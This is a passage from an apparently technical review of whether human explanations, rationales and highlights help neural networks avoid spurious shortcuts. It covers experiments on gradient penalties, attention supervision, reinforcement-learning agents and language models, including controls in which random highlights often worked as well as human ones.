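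The reason must still reach the part of the network that produces the answer, and a network can have the right concept without this happening. People can also fail to use what they know. In *Schema acquisition from a single example*, Ahn, Brewer and Mooney (1992) taught participants background information that they could use to explain what they read. Substantial learning by explanation occurred only when participants actively used that information.

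## What can an explanation tell a network that labels cannot?

Labels can teach a network which of its features should decide the answer only if those features sometimes predict different answers in the training data, because otherwise the labels fit all of them equally well.

Engineers call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models can behave very differently in use, and the paper gives examples from medical imaging, language processing and genomics. Held-out data don't expose the problem because they have the same gaps as the training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) therefore defines underspecification by how many ways of fitting the data lead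 to different out-of-distribution predictions.

Training still produces only one model. Which one depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on the network's built-in biases, which often favour the features that are easiest to extract from the input. A rationale helps if it excludes some of the rules that the labels allow.

### Colour and shape

Suppose every training picture shows either a red circle, labeled 1, or a blue square, labeled 0. The labels don't determine how to classify red squares and blue circles. Each could get either label, so four rules fit the training data perfectly.

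| Picture | Go by colour | Go by shape | Red and round | Red or round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle (in training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square (in training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square (never seen) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circle (never seen) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A million more red circles and blue squares would still fit all four rules. Highlighting the evidence for each label would not rule any of them out either, because an annotator would mark the object, and its colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Even if the annotator marked only a circle's outline, the marked pixels would be red.

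The sentence "because it is round" does better if the learner takes it to mean that being round is enough for a 1. It then excludes the colour rule, which ignores shape, and the "red and round" rule, which also requires the object to be red. It doesn't exclude "red or round". The explanation of a blue square, "because it is not round", excludes that rule, since the explanation would be incomplete if being red were also enough for a 1. Together, the two sentences leave only the shape rule.

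*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) tested whether highlights fail in this way. The first experiment used handwritten digits, with each digit in its own colour during training and the colours changed in the test. An image network scored 100% on the training set and 23% on the test set. When it mistook a zero in the colour of the training nines for a nine, its heat map fell on the zero, exactly where a person would look.

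They then built CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training but can be any colour in the test. They trained an image network with a penalty for heat maps that departed from masks of the relevant objects. The heat maps moved to the right objects, but test accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%. The masks helped more on a version with seven classes, where they raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.

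Feedback about concepts worked better than feedback through masks. Stammer and colleagues used a model in two parts. The first part lists the colour, shape, size and material of each object, and the second predicts the class from that list. Penalising the use of the wrong entries raised test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 from 81.7% to 91.3%. A single instruction never to use the colour grey raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, although the average over all classes hardly changed. The comparison with masks is uneven because the two-part model had already learned to name the attributes, and the feedback came from the true class rules, not from people. The feedback could work because the model had a separate entry for grey that a penalty could act on, which an ordinary image network lacks.

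### Two switches

Highlights can also fail when the relevant inputs are in different places. For example, a stairway light might have a switch at each end and be on when exactly one switch is up, a rule called exclusive-or. If the training data include every combination except both switches up, the rule "on if either switch is up" fits the labels just as well, and the two rules disagree only about the missing case.

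An annotator who highlights the evidence will mark both switches every time. That excludes rules that use only one switch, but ten of the sixteen possible rules for two switches use both. The labels narrow these ten to exclusive-or and "either". The highlights don't distinguish between those two, but the sentence "because exactly one switch is up" identifies the rule as exclusive-or.

Annotators could instead mark only the inputs that would change the label if flipped. Suppose the first switch is up and the second is down. Under the "either" rule, they would mark only the first, since the light would stay on if the second also went up. Under exclusive-or, they would mark both, since flipping either would turn the light off. These marks separate the rules, but only because marking the second switch, or leaving it unmarked, gives the label for the missing case, where both switches are up.

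Highlights on the judge-and-actor sentences fall short for the same reason, since they mark the words but not how to combine them.

### Rationales as constraints

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam et al., 2023) describes mathematically how a rationale narrows the choice of model. For a model h and an input x, g(h, x) is an explanation of the model's output, such as the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output. For some inputs, a person specifies a set C(x) of acceptable explanations. Training then searches for the model with the fewest errors among those whose explanations for these inputs lie in C(x).

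If we ignore a small allowance for having explanations of only some inputs, their main result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model satisfies

err(h) ≤ err(h*) + 2Rₙ(H′) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

In this formula, n is the number of labelled examples, H′ is the set of models that meet the constraints, and h* is the best model in that set. Rₙ(H′) measures the set's flexibility by how well its models can fit n random labels. Constraints reduce Rₙ, so the learner needs fewer labels. But if they exclude every good model, err(h*) rises, so a wrong rationale can do harm even when the learner follows it perfectly.

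Pukdee and colleagues calculate the size of the benefit for linear models, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the explanations fix the direction of the weights to within an angle τ. With many input dimensions, the usual limit on Rₙ is then multiplied by about sin τ. If τ is 30 degrees, the limit halves, which would take four times as many labels without explanations.

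This result is about learning faster and doesn't by itself show that a network learns the right rule. The formula covers errors on data like the training data, where the colour rule and the shape rule are both perfect. Explanations help with a red square only if C(x) excludes the colour rule, and there is no simple way to express "round" as a constraint on the gradient at each pixel.

If explanations leave fewer rules to choose from, models that start from different random weights should agree more. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) tested this by counting how often pairs of models made the same prediction, and found that models trained with reasons were very consistent. This is weak evidence that they used the right reasons, because models that all relied on colour would also agree. In a more informative test, the researchers planted spurious features in the training data, and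 the models trained with reasons were the most accurate on clean test data across all datasets and sample sizes.

### Separate routes to the answer and the explanation

Constraints of this kind act on the model's rule for choosing the label. Training a network to write explanations is different, as we can see by splitting the probability of an answer y and an explanation e for an input x:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

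This identity holds for any answer and explanation. To learn both, a network must learn the two factors on the right, but it can learn them separately. In the colour and shape example, it could choose the label by colour, then write "because it is round" after every 1 and "because it is not round" after every 0. It would fit the labels and the explanations perfectly without detecting shape. Given a red square, it would answer 1 "because it is round".

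More varied explanations would prevent this trick. If the network had to name the exact shape in its explanation, it would need to detect the shape. But it could still use colour for the answer and shape only for the explanation, and then it would label the red square 1 "because it is square".

The routes to the answer and the explanation share weights, so the answer could still draw on the representation of shape that the explanation requires. But if colour predicts the labels almost perfectly, a network that answers from colour makes almost no error on them, and training on the labels then does little to change how it answers.

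If the network writes the explanation first, the split becomes p(e | x) · p(y | x, e), so the answer can depend on the explanation. But this order doesn't guarantee that it will, because the network may still ignore the explanation, or choose the answer by colour before writing an explanation to match.

An explanation must therefore constrain the computation that gives the label if it is to teach a network the right reason. Stammer and colleagues did this directly by penalising the model for using grey. When a network only predicts explanations, the constraint is indirect and acts through the shared weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether that is enough.

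### Explanations as inputs, targets or priors

Hase and Bansal describe where an explanation can enter training. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximize p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ), where X is the inputs and Y is the targets. An explanation can be added to the targets, for the network to predict, or to the inputs. It can also shape the prior p(θ), which expresses a preference among weights before the labels are considered, as penalties on heat maps do.

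The same information can often play more than one of these roles. In a regression with a single weight, for example, a teacher can lead the learner to any estimate by either adding one invented data point or changing the prior. Hase and Bansal still thought that using explanations as inputs was the most promising approach for language models. Asking people to explain each new case would be expensive, and their explanations often give away the label. Hase and Bansal therefore had the model search the explanations of its training examples for ones that might help with the new case.

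They tested this on an artificial task in which each input is a string of twenty integers. In one example, the first integer, 962, stands for a rule about the numbers 80, 40, 17 and 27. The second integer, 1, means that the model should compare the 80s with the 40s and ignore the 17s and 27s. The label is 1 because the string contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation is the list 962, 80, 40, 17, 27, which also applies to other strings that begin with 962.

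When the data contained only a few rules, RoBERTa-base learned them from the labelled strings and did as well as when it was given the rule. With 500 rules and ten strings for each, its accuracy fell to as low as 62.2% without explanations but exceeded 98% with retrieved explanations. Training on ten times as many labelled strings without explanations raised accuracy to only 87.1%. The labels therefore contained the information, but the model needed far fewer labelled strings to learn it when it also had explanations.

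The model also needed a way to find the relevant explanation. Without the first integer, which matched a string with its explanation, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. Imprecise explanations reduced accuracy less. With each number in the list randomly shifted by up to two, the model still reached about 92% by combining several explanations.

Another of their experiments recreates the colour and shape problem with numbers. In the training strings, the 80s outnumbered the 40s exactly when the 17s outnumbered the 27s. In the test strings, the two comparisons agreed only half the time. Explanations did not lead the model to use the right pair, even when they listed only that pair. Accuracy was around 75%, which is what a model would score by using the numerical version of "red or round" and answering 1 whenever either comparison favours 1. That rule is always right when the comparisons agree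 and right half the time when they don't.

The explanations enabled the model to solve the task only when they listed all four numbers and the two comparisons were uncorrelated in training. The model then scored above 99%. Hase and Bansal point out that a list of the right two integers may look to us like an instruction to count them, but to the model it is just more integers in the string. The model has to learn from the labels how to interpret the list. When the comparisons always agree, the labels fit several interpretations, so the explanation is as underspecified as the task it was meant to clarify. A learner that already understands the explanation does not need the labels to interpret it.

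On three existing datasets with human explanations, retrieving explanations made no significant difference. Trained on all of e-SNLI, RoBERTa scored 91.1% without retrieved explanations and 91.4% with them. Scores were also nearly identical on the other two datasets, SemEval and TACRED, where the task is to identify the relation between two people or things in a sentence. On TACRED, increasing the labelled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised the score by 1.3 points.

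Hase and Bansal conclude that these datasets fail at least one of six conditions for success, but they could not tell which. Two of the conditions are that an explanation helps with examples other than its own and that the model can interpret it. Human explanations may well fail the first of these two. "Not all babies are blonde" explains why a premise about a baby and a guitar doesn't settle whether the baby is blonde, but it helps little with a pair about a football match. SemEval and TACRED also had only 203 and 169 explanations, for thousands of labelled sentences.

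### Agents that predict explanations

In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, explanations were targets and the learners started with no knowledge of language. The learners were agents trained by reinforcement learning, meaning they tried actions in a simulated room and received a reward for success. Each agent's memory fed two separate outputs, one that chose actions and one that wrote explanations, so the explanations could affect behaviour only through the weights that the outputs shared.

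The agent had to find the odd one out among four objects. One object might be the only green one, while the shapes, textures and positions came in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. Because of the pairs, the agent needed to compare all four. A random choice would be right a quarter of the time.

During training, a computer generated two kinds of explanation. Property explanations described an object when the agent came near it, for instance as a red, horizontally striped triangle in the corner. Reward explanations followed the agent's choice of an object and gave the reason for its success or failure, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agents received no explanations in the test.

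In a two-dimensional room, agents trained with both kinds of explanation chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents trained without explanations. In a three-dimensional room, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%. In the two-dimensional room, the agents without explanations mostly succeeded when the odd object differed in position, and sometimes when it differed in colour. They hardly learned to use shape or texture. Explanations helped agents learn to use features beyond those that were easiest to detect.

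Either kind of explanation was enough in the flat room, though agents learned faster with both. Property explanations helped more in the three-dimensional room, probably because the agent couldn't see all the objects at once and had to remember what it had seen.

Another experiment closely matches the colour and shape example. In training, the rewarded object was the odd one out in colour, shape and texture, so each feature alone predicted the reward perfectly. In the test, one object had an odd colour, another an odd shape and a third an odd texture, and the fourth had nothing unusual. Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55.4% of the time, by shape 24.2% and by texture 15.4%.

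Other agents were trained the same way, but with explanations that mentioned only one feature. Agents given colour explanations chose by colour 95.5% of the time, those given shape explanations chose by shape 87.5% of the time, and those given texture explanations chose by texture 86.2% of the time. The rewards were the same in every condition and the explanations differed only in the feature they named, so their content must have made the difference. A general benefit from predicting extra text would not have led the agents to choose three different objects. There were only three training runs per condition, but the effects are very large.

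It is less clear how the content had this effect. These agents predicted both kinds of explanation, so they learned both to name the texture of every nearby object and to say that texture made a choice correct. Naming textures may have been enough to make texture the easiest feature to use. Lampinen and colleagues found that agents in the flat room became good at predicting explanations well before they mastered the task, which fits this account. If it is right, the agents preferred texture because the explanations had made it prominent, and they need not have treated it as the reason for the reward.

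Their hardest task required agents to experiment. In each episode of four trials, the agent was rewarded for choosing the object that was unique in one particular feature, but it couldn't see which feature that was. In the first three trials, no object was unique at the start, but the agent could use a magic wand to change one object's colour, shape or texture. If it changed a colour, chose the object that was now unique in colour and received a reward, then colour was the relevant feature. In the harder version, the features came in pairs, so changing one object made its former partner unique, and the agent had to choose the partner. In the fourth trial, the wand no longer worked, and a correct choice earned ten times as much.

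Agents trained with explanations succeeded 96.9% of the time on the easy version and 90.5% on the hard one. Those trained without them scored 24.0% and 24.6%, about chance. The explanations named the feature that mattered, but the agents had to predict this text and never received it as input. In the test, they had to find the feature with the wand. Reward explanations were essential on the hard version, where agents trained with only property explanations learned nothing.

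Several controls support the view that the content of the explanations mattered:

- Random explanations, which might describe objects from any room, gave no benefit.
- Explanations that fitted the room but ignored what the agent was doing led to slower learning on the basic task and none on the experimenting task.
- Training agents to reconstruct the whole image, which contains more information than a sentence, was not enough. The agents without explanations in the flat room already did this.
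- Extra practice at picking out, say, the red object did little for the odd-one-out task.

Explanations brought no advantage when only position and colour could matter, which the agents learned easily anyway. They also didn't help as inputs, and giving them as both inputs and targets made the targets less useful. This seems to contradict Hase and Bansal's preference for inputs, but their RoBERTa model could search its training explanations for help with a new case, whereas the agents had no explanations in the test and could simply copy them from the input in training.

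A network can learn to explain and to act by the separate routes described above, but these agents did not, perhaps because rewards alone taught them so little about shape and texture. Pretrained language models have less to gain from explanations, which may be why the studies that Hase and Bansal reviewed found no benefit.

### From designed tasks to natural data

A computer wrote every explanation in these experiments. The explanations were always true, and they used a small, regular vocabulary to name the features that mattered. Human explanations are often incomplete, and natural features are seldom as easy to separate as colour and texture. Language models, however, have already learned what the words in an explanation mean, and this prior knowledge was the main thing missing from Hase and Bansal's integer task.

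Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested how far this knowledge goes. They described the experimenting task in words to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and put four worked examples in its prompt. Of the three features, only two ever mattered in the examples, and the third mattered in the test. The model succeeded only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and most reliably with both. They also repeated the three-feature test with agents that learned by imitating an expert, and these agents too chose by whichever feature was named in their explanations.

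Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) made the closest comparison for natural text in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave two versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, positive film reviews might be labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or for subject. They then tested the models on texts where the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

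Both the original GPT-3 and a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions strongly preferred sentiment to the alternatives. On MNLI, the original followed word overlap in 69.5% of the test cases where overlap and entailment disagreed, compared with 39.2% for the instruction-trained version.

Si and colleagues then added a short explanation to each example, such as that the review ends with an exclamation mark, so the answer is 1. When the explanations used the less usual feature, the instruction-trained model followed that feature 33.8 percentage points more often on average. Replacing half of the examples with ones whose labels fit only that feature produced a smaller increase of 21.1 points.

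Results for individual features varied widely around the average. Explanations about whether a text came from a government document or a work of fiction raised the instruction-trained model's use of that feature from 28.7% to 76.4%. Explanations about word overlap raised its use of overlap only from 39.2% to 42.3%, and lowered the original model's use of it from 69.5% to 50.0%. Clearly naming a feature was therefore not enough to make a model use it. Today's models follow instructions much better than either version of GPT-3, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

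When spurious cues occur naturally in pictures, the person writing the prompt may also not know what they are. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) asked models that handle images and text to look for spurious features, describe them and then answer without relying on them. GPT-4o's accuracy on pictures with spurious cues rose from 42.9% to 58.1%, still well below its accuracy of about 80% on pictures without them. Asking the models to reason step by step, without mentioning spurious features, made no significant difference.

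Prompts like these leave a model's weights unchanged. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) show in *Inoculation Prompting* that added text can also change what a model learns from the same labels. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. In the test data, this pattern was reversed.

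For some models, the training prompts included an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance. When tested without this instruction, these models relied on ambiance much less than models trained without it. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Instructions that named another concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so the effect depended on the instruction's content. Wichers and colleagues suggest that requesting a behaviour during training keeps the model from learning to produce it unasked.

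This is almost the reverse of rationale supervision, since the text names the wrong reason for the label instead of the right one. It does show, on real reviews, that words can determine which of two rules a pretrained network learns from the labels. But the researchers had planted the correlation themselves and knew exactly what to name. Tags listing each review's topics also made the cue easy to find, although the method worked without tags in a second experiment, where the spurious cue was food. Someone who writes a rationale for an ordinary dataset usually doesn't know which shortcut the network would otherwise learn, and may leave out the detail that would exclude it.

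## Does marking the relevant evidence make a network rely on it?

People can highlight the evidence for an answer without knowing which shortcut a network would otherwise learn. Highlights cannot separate an object's colour from its shape, because marking the object marks both. But many shortcuts lie outside the evidence, in the background of a photograph or the punctuation of a review, and highlights could exclude these if training made the network's answers depend on the marked parts.

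Most methods try to make the network rely on the highlighted evidence by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. This term is small when a measure of how much the network uses each part of the input agrees with the highlights. The two most common measures are the gradient and attention, a quantity inside language models.

### Penalising the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained small networks to minimise

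L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

(Andrew Ross, the first author, is not the Ross who studied self-rationalization with Peters and Marasović.) In this formula, n indexes the training examples, k the classes and j the input features, such as pixels. The label yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class, so the first sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In the gradient penalty, xₙⱼ is the value of feature j in example n, and Aₙⱼ is 1 if a person has marked that feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∂/∂xₙⱼ is the rate at which the summed log probabilities change with that feature. The final sum penalizes large network weights θᵢ. λ₁ sets the strength of the gradient penalty, and λ₂ sets the strength of the weight penalty.

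Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 in most of their experiments. If the log probabilities change at a rate of 0.02 as an irrelevant pixel gets brighter, that pixel adds 1,000 × 0.02², or 0.4, to the loss. This is about the same as the loss from giving the correct class a probability of 67%. They recommend choosing λ₁ so that the gradient penalty and the penalty for wrong answers are of similar size. The usual method of picking the value with the best accuracy on held-out data fails if those data contain the same shortcut.

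The marks show what to ignore, unlike ordinary highlights, which mark what is relevant. The researchers could instead have required large gradients on the relevant features. But a network that is already confident should barely respond to small changes in any feature, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

Their best-known test, Decoy MNIST, uses images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network's accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, compared with 96% in the test on ordinary digits. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

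In another test, a network could sort 25-pixel pictures into two classes equally well by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network always learned to use the corners, but after the researchers marked them as irrelevant, it used the top row. The researchers needed to mark only about 5% of the pictures, or 50 pictures if they included those in every training batch. With little data, the network did worse when it could not use the corners. The top-row rule is harder to learn because the three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while the corners can match in only 4.

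These experiments show that a gradient penalty can change which rule a network learns, and the decoy test shows the change in the network's behaviour as well as in a heat map. But the researchers had built the shortcuts themselves, knew exactly where they were, and kept them in different pixels from the real evidence. Decoy MNIST did not even require human marks. Ross and colleagues also trained one network without them, then trained a second with a penalty on its gradients wherever the first network's had been largest. The second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits. Someone still has to decide which network has the better reasons, but that takes much less work than marking thousands of pictures. A later method, the neural harmonizer, aligns image networks with maps of what people find important in photographs, where nobody has planted the shortcut.

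### Supervising attention

BERT and most later language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a list of numbers for each one. In every layer, it updates a token's numbers using a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and the weights in this average are the attention weights. Each layer computes several such averages in parallel, in units called heads. To classify a text, BERT adds a special classification token and works out the answer from that token's numbers after the last layer. In a given head, the attention from the classification token to token i is

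aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√m) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√m)

where q is a list of m numbers computed from the classification token, kᵢ is a similar list computed from token i, and q·kᵢ is large when the two lists match. The division makes the weights add up to one.

Attention regularisation trains these weights to match human highlights by minimising

L = L_c + λL_r

L_c is the ordinary classification loss, L_r measures how far the attention weights are from a target, and λ sets how much this mismatch counts. L_r is often the squared error, Σᵢ (aᵢ − dᵢ)², where aᵢ is the attention weight on token i and dᵢ is its target. If an annotator highlights only "hate" in "I hate this movie", the target could be 1 for "hate" and 0 for the other words. Equal attention to all four words then gives an L_r of 0.75, while a weight of 0.7 on "hate" and 0.1 on each of the others gives 0.12.

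A low L_r does not guarantee that "hate" determines the answer. By the last layer, the numbers stored for each token already contain information from other tokens, so a network can attend to "hate" and still draw on the rest of the sentence.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, applied this method to BERT using the e-SNLI annotations. They used the highlighted words and the words that the written explanations shared with the sentence pair. For example, the explanation "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims" picks out "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". They supervised only three of the twelve heads in the last layer, because supervising all of them gave smaller gains.

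Averaged over 25 training runs, accuracy on SNLI rose from 89.8% to 90.2%. On the SNLI pairs that a model could not label from the hypothesis alone, it rose from 79.4% to 80.2%, and on two MNLI test sets it rose by 0.8 and 0.9 points. On HANS, it rose from 56.8% to 58.4%, which is still close to the 50% that a model using the word-overlap shortcut would score. Highlights do not show how the marked words combine, so one would expect only a small gain on HANS.

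### Three explanations for a gain

When highlights improve accuracy, the network may be making better use of the evidence, as intended. But the extra loss may also act as noise that makes it harder for the network to overfit. Or the attention weights may change while the answers depend on the same features as before. The heat map then looks more human, but any gain in accuracy must have another cause.

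If noise explains a gain, random highlights should help about as much as human ones. If the network uses the evidence better, human highlights should help most, especially where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and different attribution methods should all show that the network depends more on the marked words. If only attention has changed, only the measure supervised during training will change.

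To test whether noise had an effect, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights among the words, much as researchers have done with written explanations. With shuffled targets, accuracy fell to 89.5% on SNLI and 78.8% on the harder pairs, below BERT without attention training. The human targets did better than either alternative, so their content probably mattered.

They also found a possible reason for the gain. Untrained attention went mostly to the hypothesis, with only 23% going to the premise and the marker after it. Supervising all twelve heads raised this share to 51%. A model that neglects the premise cannot be judging how the sentences relate, so this looks like better use of the evidence. Shuffling within each sentence preserved the balance between premise and hypothesis but not the gain, which suggests that it also mattered which words received the attention.

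### Random maps in visual question answering

Researchers working on networks that answer questions about pictures had earlier reported much larger gains from human highlights. They used the VQA-CP dataset, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. If "white" is the usual answer to questions about colour in training, a network that guesses "white" without using the picture will do badly on the test.

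Two methods, HINT and SCR, trained networks to be more sensitive to the image regions that people considered relevant. HINT penalised a network if ranking the regions by their effect on its probability for the correct answer gave a different order from the human ranking. SCR penalised it if an unimportant region affected the correct answer more than an important one did. Both methods raised test accuracy by eight to ten points, and the researchers attributed the gains to the human guidance.

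Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with misleading guidance and found that it improved accuracy about as much as human guidance did. The original network scored 40.1% on the VQA-CP test. With human guidance, HINT raised this to 48.2% and SCR to 49.1%. With inverted importance scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant, HINT reached 48.0% and SCR 49.2%. With random scores that changed on every pass through the data, they reached 48.1% and 49.2%. Networks trained with human guidance and networks trained with misleading guidance also tended to get the same questions right, agreeing on about nine questions in ten.

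The gain came from doing worse on the training data. HINT lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%, and SCR to 75.9%. Both methods seem to have weakened the network's memory of the common answers, which helps only when those answers change between training and test. On a related dataset where they stay the same, accuracy on new questions fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with either method. Shrestha and colleagues also removed the maps and added a loss that pushed the score of every answer towards zero. Test accuracy still reached 48.9% when they applied this loss to only 1% of the training data.

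Networks given human guidance were better at finding the relevant regions than networks given misleading guidance. But for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the region that most influenced the answer was not among the three that people considered most relevant.

Ying and colleagues replied with VISFIS, which uses highlights in four ways. Suppose the question is about the colour of a ball. The sufficiency objective hides everything except the ball and trains the network to answer correctly. The uncertainty objective hides the ball and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the possible answers. The invariance objective penalises the influence of regions outside the ball, much like the gradient penalty of 2017. The alignment objective rewards agreement between the network's gradients and the human importance scores. The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives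 probably constrain the answer more directly than a heat map does, because they change the network's input and train its response.

On computer-generated scenes, VISFIS raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%, while the same method with random highlights scored 33.3%. On two datasets of natural images, it raised accuracy from 31.8% to 34.9% and from 28.8% to 31.2%, and random highlights again reduced accuracy. Ying and colleagues also tested HINT and SCR, and neither significantly beat the best model trained without highlights.

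However, people directly supplied the highlights for only one of the three datasets, by using a mouse to uncover parts of a blurred picture. On that dataset, the gain over the best model without highlights was 1.9 points. For the other two, the researchers derived the relevant objects from scene descriptions and the programs that had generated the questions.

Part of the benefit also came from hiding regions of the picture, even when people hadn't chosen them. On the computer-generated scenes, the sufficiency objective alone added 4.1 points with correct highlights and 2.3 points when it hid regions at random. The full method produced the most accurate network but did not make its attributions more human-like. Their rank correlation with the highlights was 0.23, compared with 0.29 for the original network and 0.37 for the network trained with the alignment objective alone.

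Ying and colleagues examined about four million predictions to see when human-like attributions accompanied correct answers. Among predictions whose attributions tested as faithful, about 90% were correct when the attributions best matched human highlights, and about 12.5% were correct when they matched worst. When attributions were unfaithful, their match with human highlights had almost no relation to accuracy. These are correlations, but they support the case for distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness.

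### Random tokens in text classification

In *BERT, are you paying attention?* (2026), Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues ran the most extensive test of attention regularisation against random highlights. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a more recent transformer, on film reviews, hate speech and opinions on public issues, with training sets ranging from 100 examples to the full dataset. They compared five versions of L_r and tested the models on new data from the same source and from other sources.

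The wrong-rationale control replaced the tokens that people had highlighted in each text with the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Where possible, these came only from tokens that nobody had highlighted, so the control directed attention away from the human evidence. It often helped about as much as the human highlights did, although one would expect it to do harm.

For example, BERT was trained on 500 film reviews, with or without a loss that adds up the attention outside highlighted tokens. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its F1 score was .53 without attention training, .78 with human highlights and .77 with random ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many members of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. With the full training set of 1,472 reviews, the scores were .79, .80 and .78, so attention training added little. In another setting,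 random highlights lowered the score. With 100 training reviews and the squared-error loss, BERT scored .57 on new film reviews without attention training, .71 with human highlights and .41 with random ones.

The large gain with 500 reviews partly reflects unreliable training. Each score is an average of three runs, and on Yelp the standard deviation was .17 without attention training and about .02 or .03 with it. Attention training seems to have prevented runs in which BERT failed to learn the task, and preventing such failures does not require information about the evidence.

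Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the attention loss limits overfitting by acting as noise. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that a model could fit the training data only by memorising it. Without attention training, BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With attention training, neither model converged, and human and random highlights produced similar curves. Training a model to spread its attention evenly gave about the same accuracy as no attention training. The benefit therefore depended on the kind of attention loss, but not on choosing the right words.

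The result seems to conflict with Stacey and colleagues' finding that shuffled highlights reduced accuracy. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Stacey and colleagues trained on about 550,000 sentence pairs, which makes overfitting less likely, while Herrewijnen and colleagues found the largest gains with 100 or 200 examples.

The targets may also have contributed. For the losses that compare attention with target weights, Herrewijnen and colleagues gave each highlighted token about 2.7 times the weight of any other token. People had highlighted 33 of the 489 tokens in the average film review, so a model that matched the target exactly would still give about 84% of its attention to unhighlighted tokens. The human target therefore differed little from the random one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because random tokens also did well in the Yelp example, where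 the loss penalised all attention outside the chosen words.

To find out which words the models were using, the researchers applied SHAP, an attribution method that estimates each token's contribution from how the output changes when parts of the text are missing. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted token scored higher than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one, which is 50% by chance. For BERT trained on 500 short film-review snippets, human highlights raised this probability from 42% to 82% for attention, but only from 60% to 63% for SHAP. Random highlights gave 61% for SHAP. Across the datasets, models with more human-like attention did not tend to have more human-like SHAP scores. On this evidence, most of the change was in attention alone, and noise accounted for much of the gain in accuracy.

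### Planted punctuation

Ordinary test sets may not show whether human highlights discourage shortcuts, since nobody knows which shortcuts the models are using. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore planted a shortcut in 25%, 50% or 75% of a set of 500 film reviews. They changed every full stop and question mark in the altered positive reviews to an exclamation mark, and every full stop and exclamation mark in the altered negative reviews to a question mark.

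They then tested the models on reviews with the same cue, with no planted cue, and with the cue flipped, so that positive reviews had question marks and negative ones had exclamation marks. BERT scored 1.00 when the cue agreed with the label, with or without attention training. The table shows its F1 scores on the other tests with the squared-error loss.

| Attention training | 25% altered: flipped | 25% altered: no cue | 50% altered: flipped | 50% altered: no cue | 75% altered: flipped | 75% altered: no cue |
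|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .07 | .89 | .00 | .83 | .00 | .55 |
| Random tokens | .09 | .86 | .00 | .80 | .00 | .57 |
| Human highlights | .27 | .90 | .07 | .86 | .01 | .83 |

With 25% of the reviews altered, BERT had to learn sentiment from the other 75%, and its score of .89 without a cue shows that it did. But when the punctuation contradicted the words, it nearly always followed the punctuation, scoring only .07. Training with human highlights raised that score to .27, while training with random tokens raised it only to .09. The random tokens never included exclamation marks or question marks, so both kinds of training encouraged the model to attend less to the cue. That can't explain the advantage of the human highlights, which most likely came from directing attention towards the words that express sentiment.

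The score of .27 was the best among the five losses, but it is still far below the about .50 that a model would get by guessing. With the other four losses, human highlights gave flipped scores between .07 and .23, and random tokens gave scores between .07 and .11.

When 75% of the reviews were altered, human highlights raised BERT's score without a cue from .55 to .83, so it had become much better at judging a review from its words. But its score with the cue flipped was .01, which means it almost always followed the punctuation when the words disagreed with it. Testing only on ordinary reviews would not have shown that BERT still relied on this shortcut.

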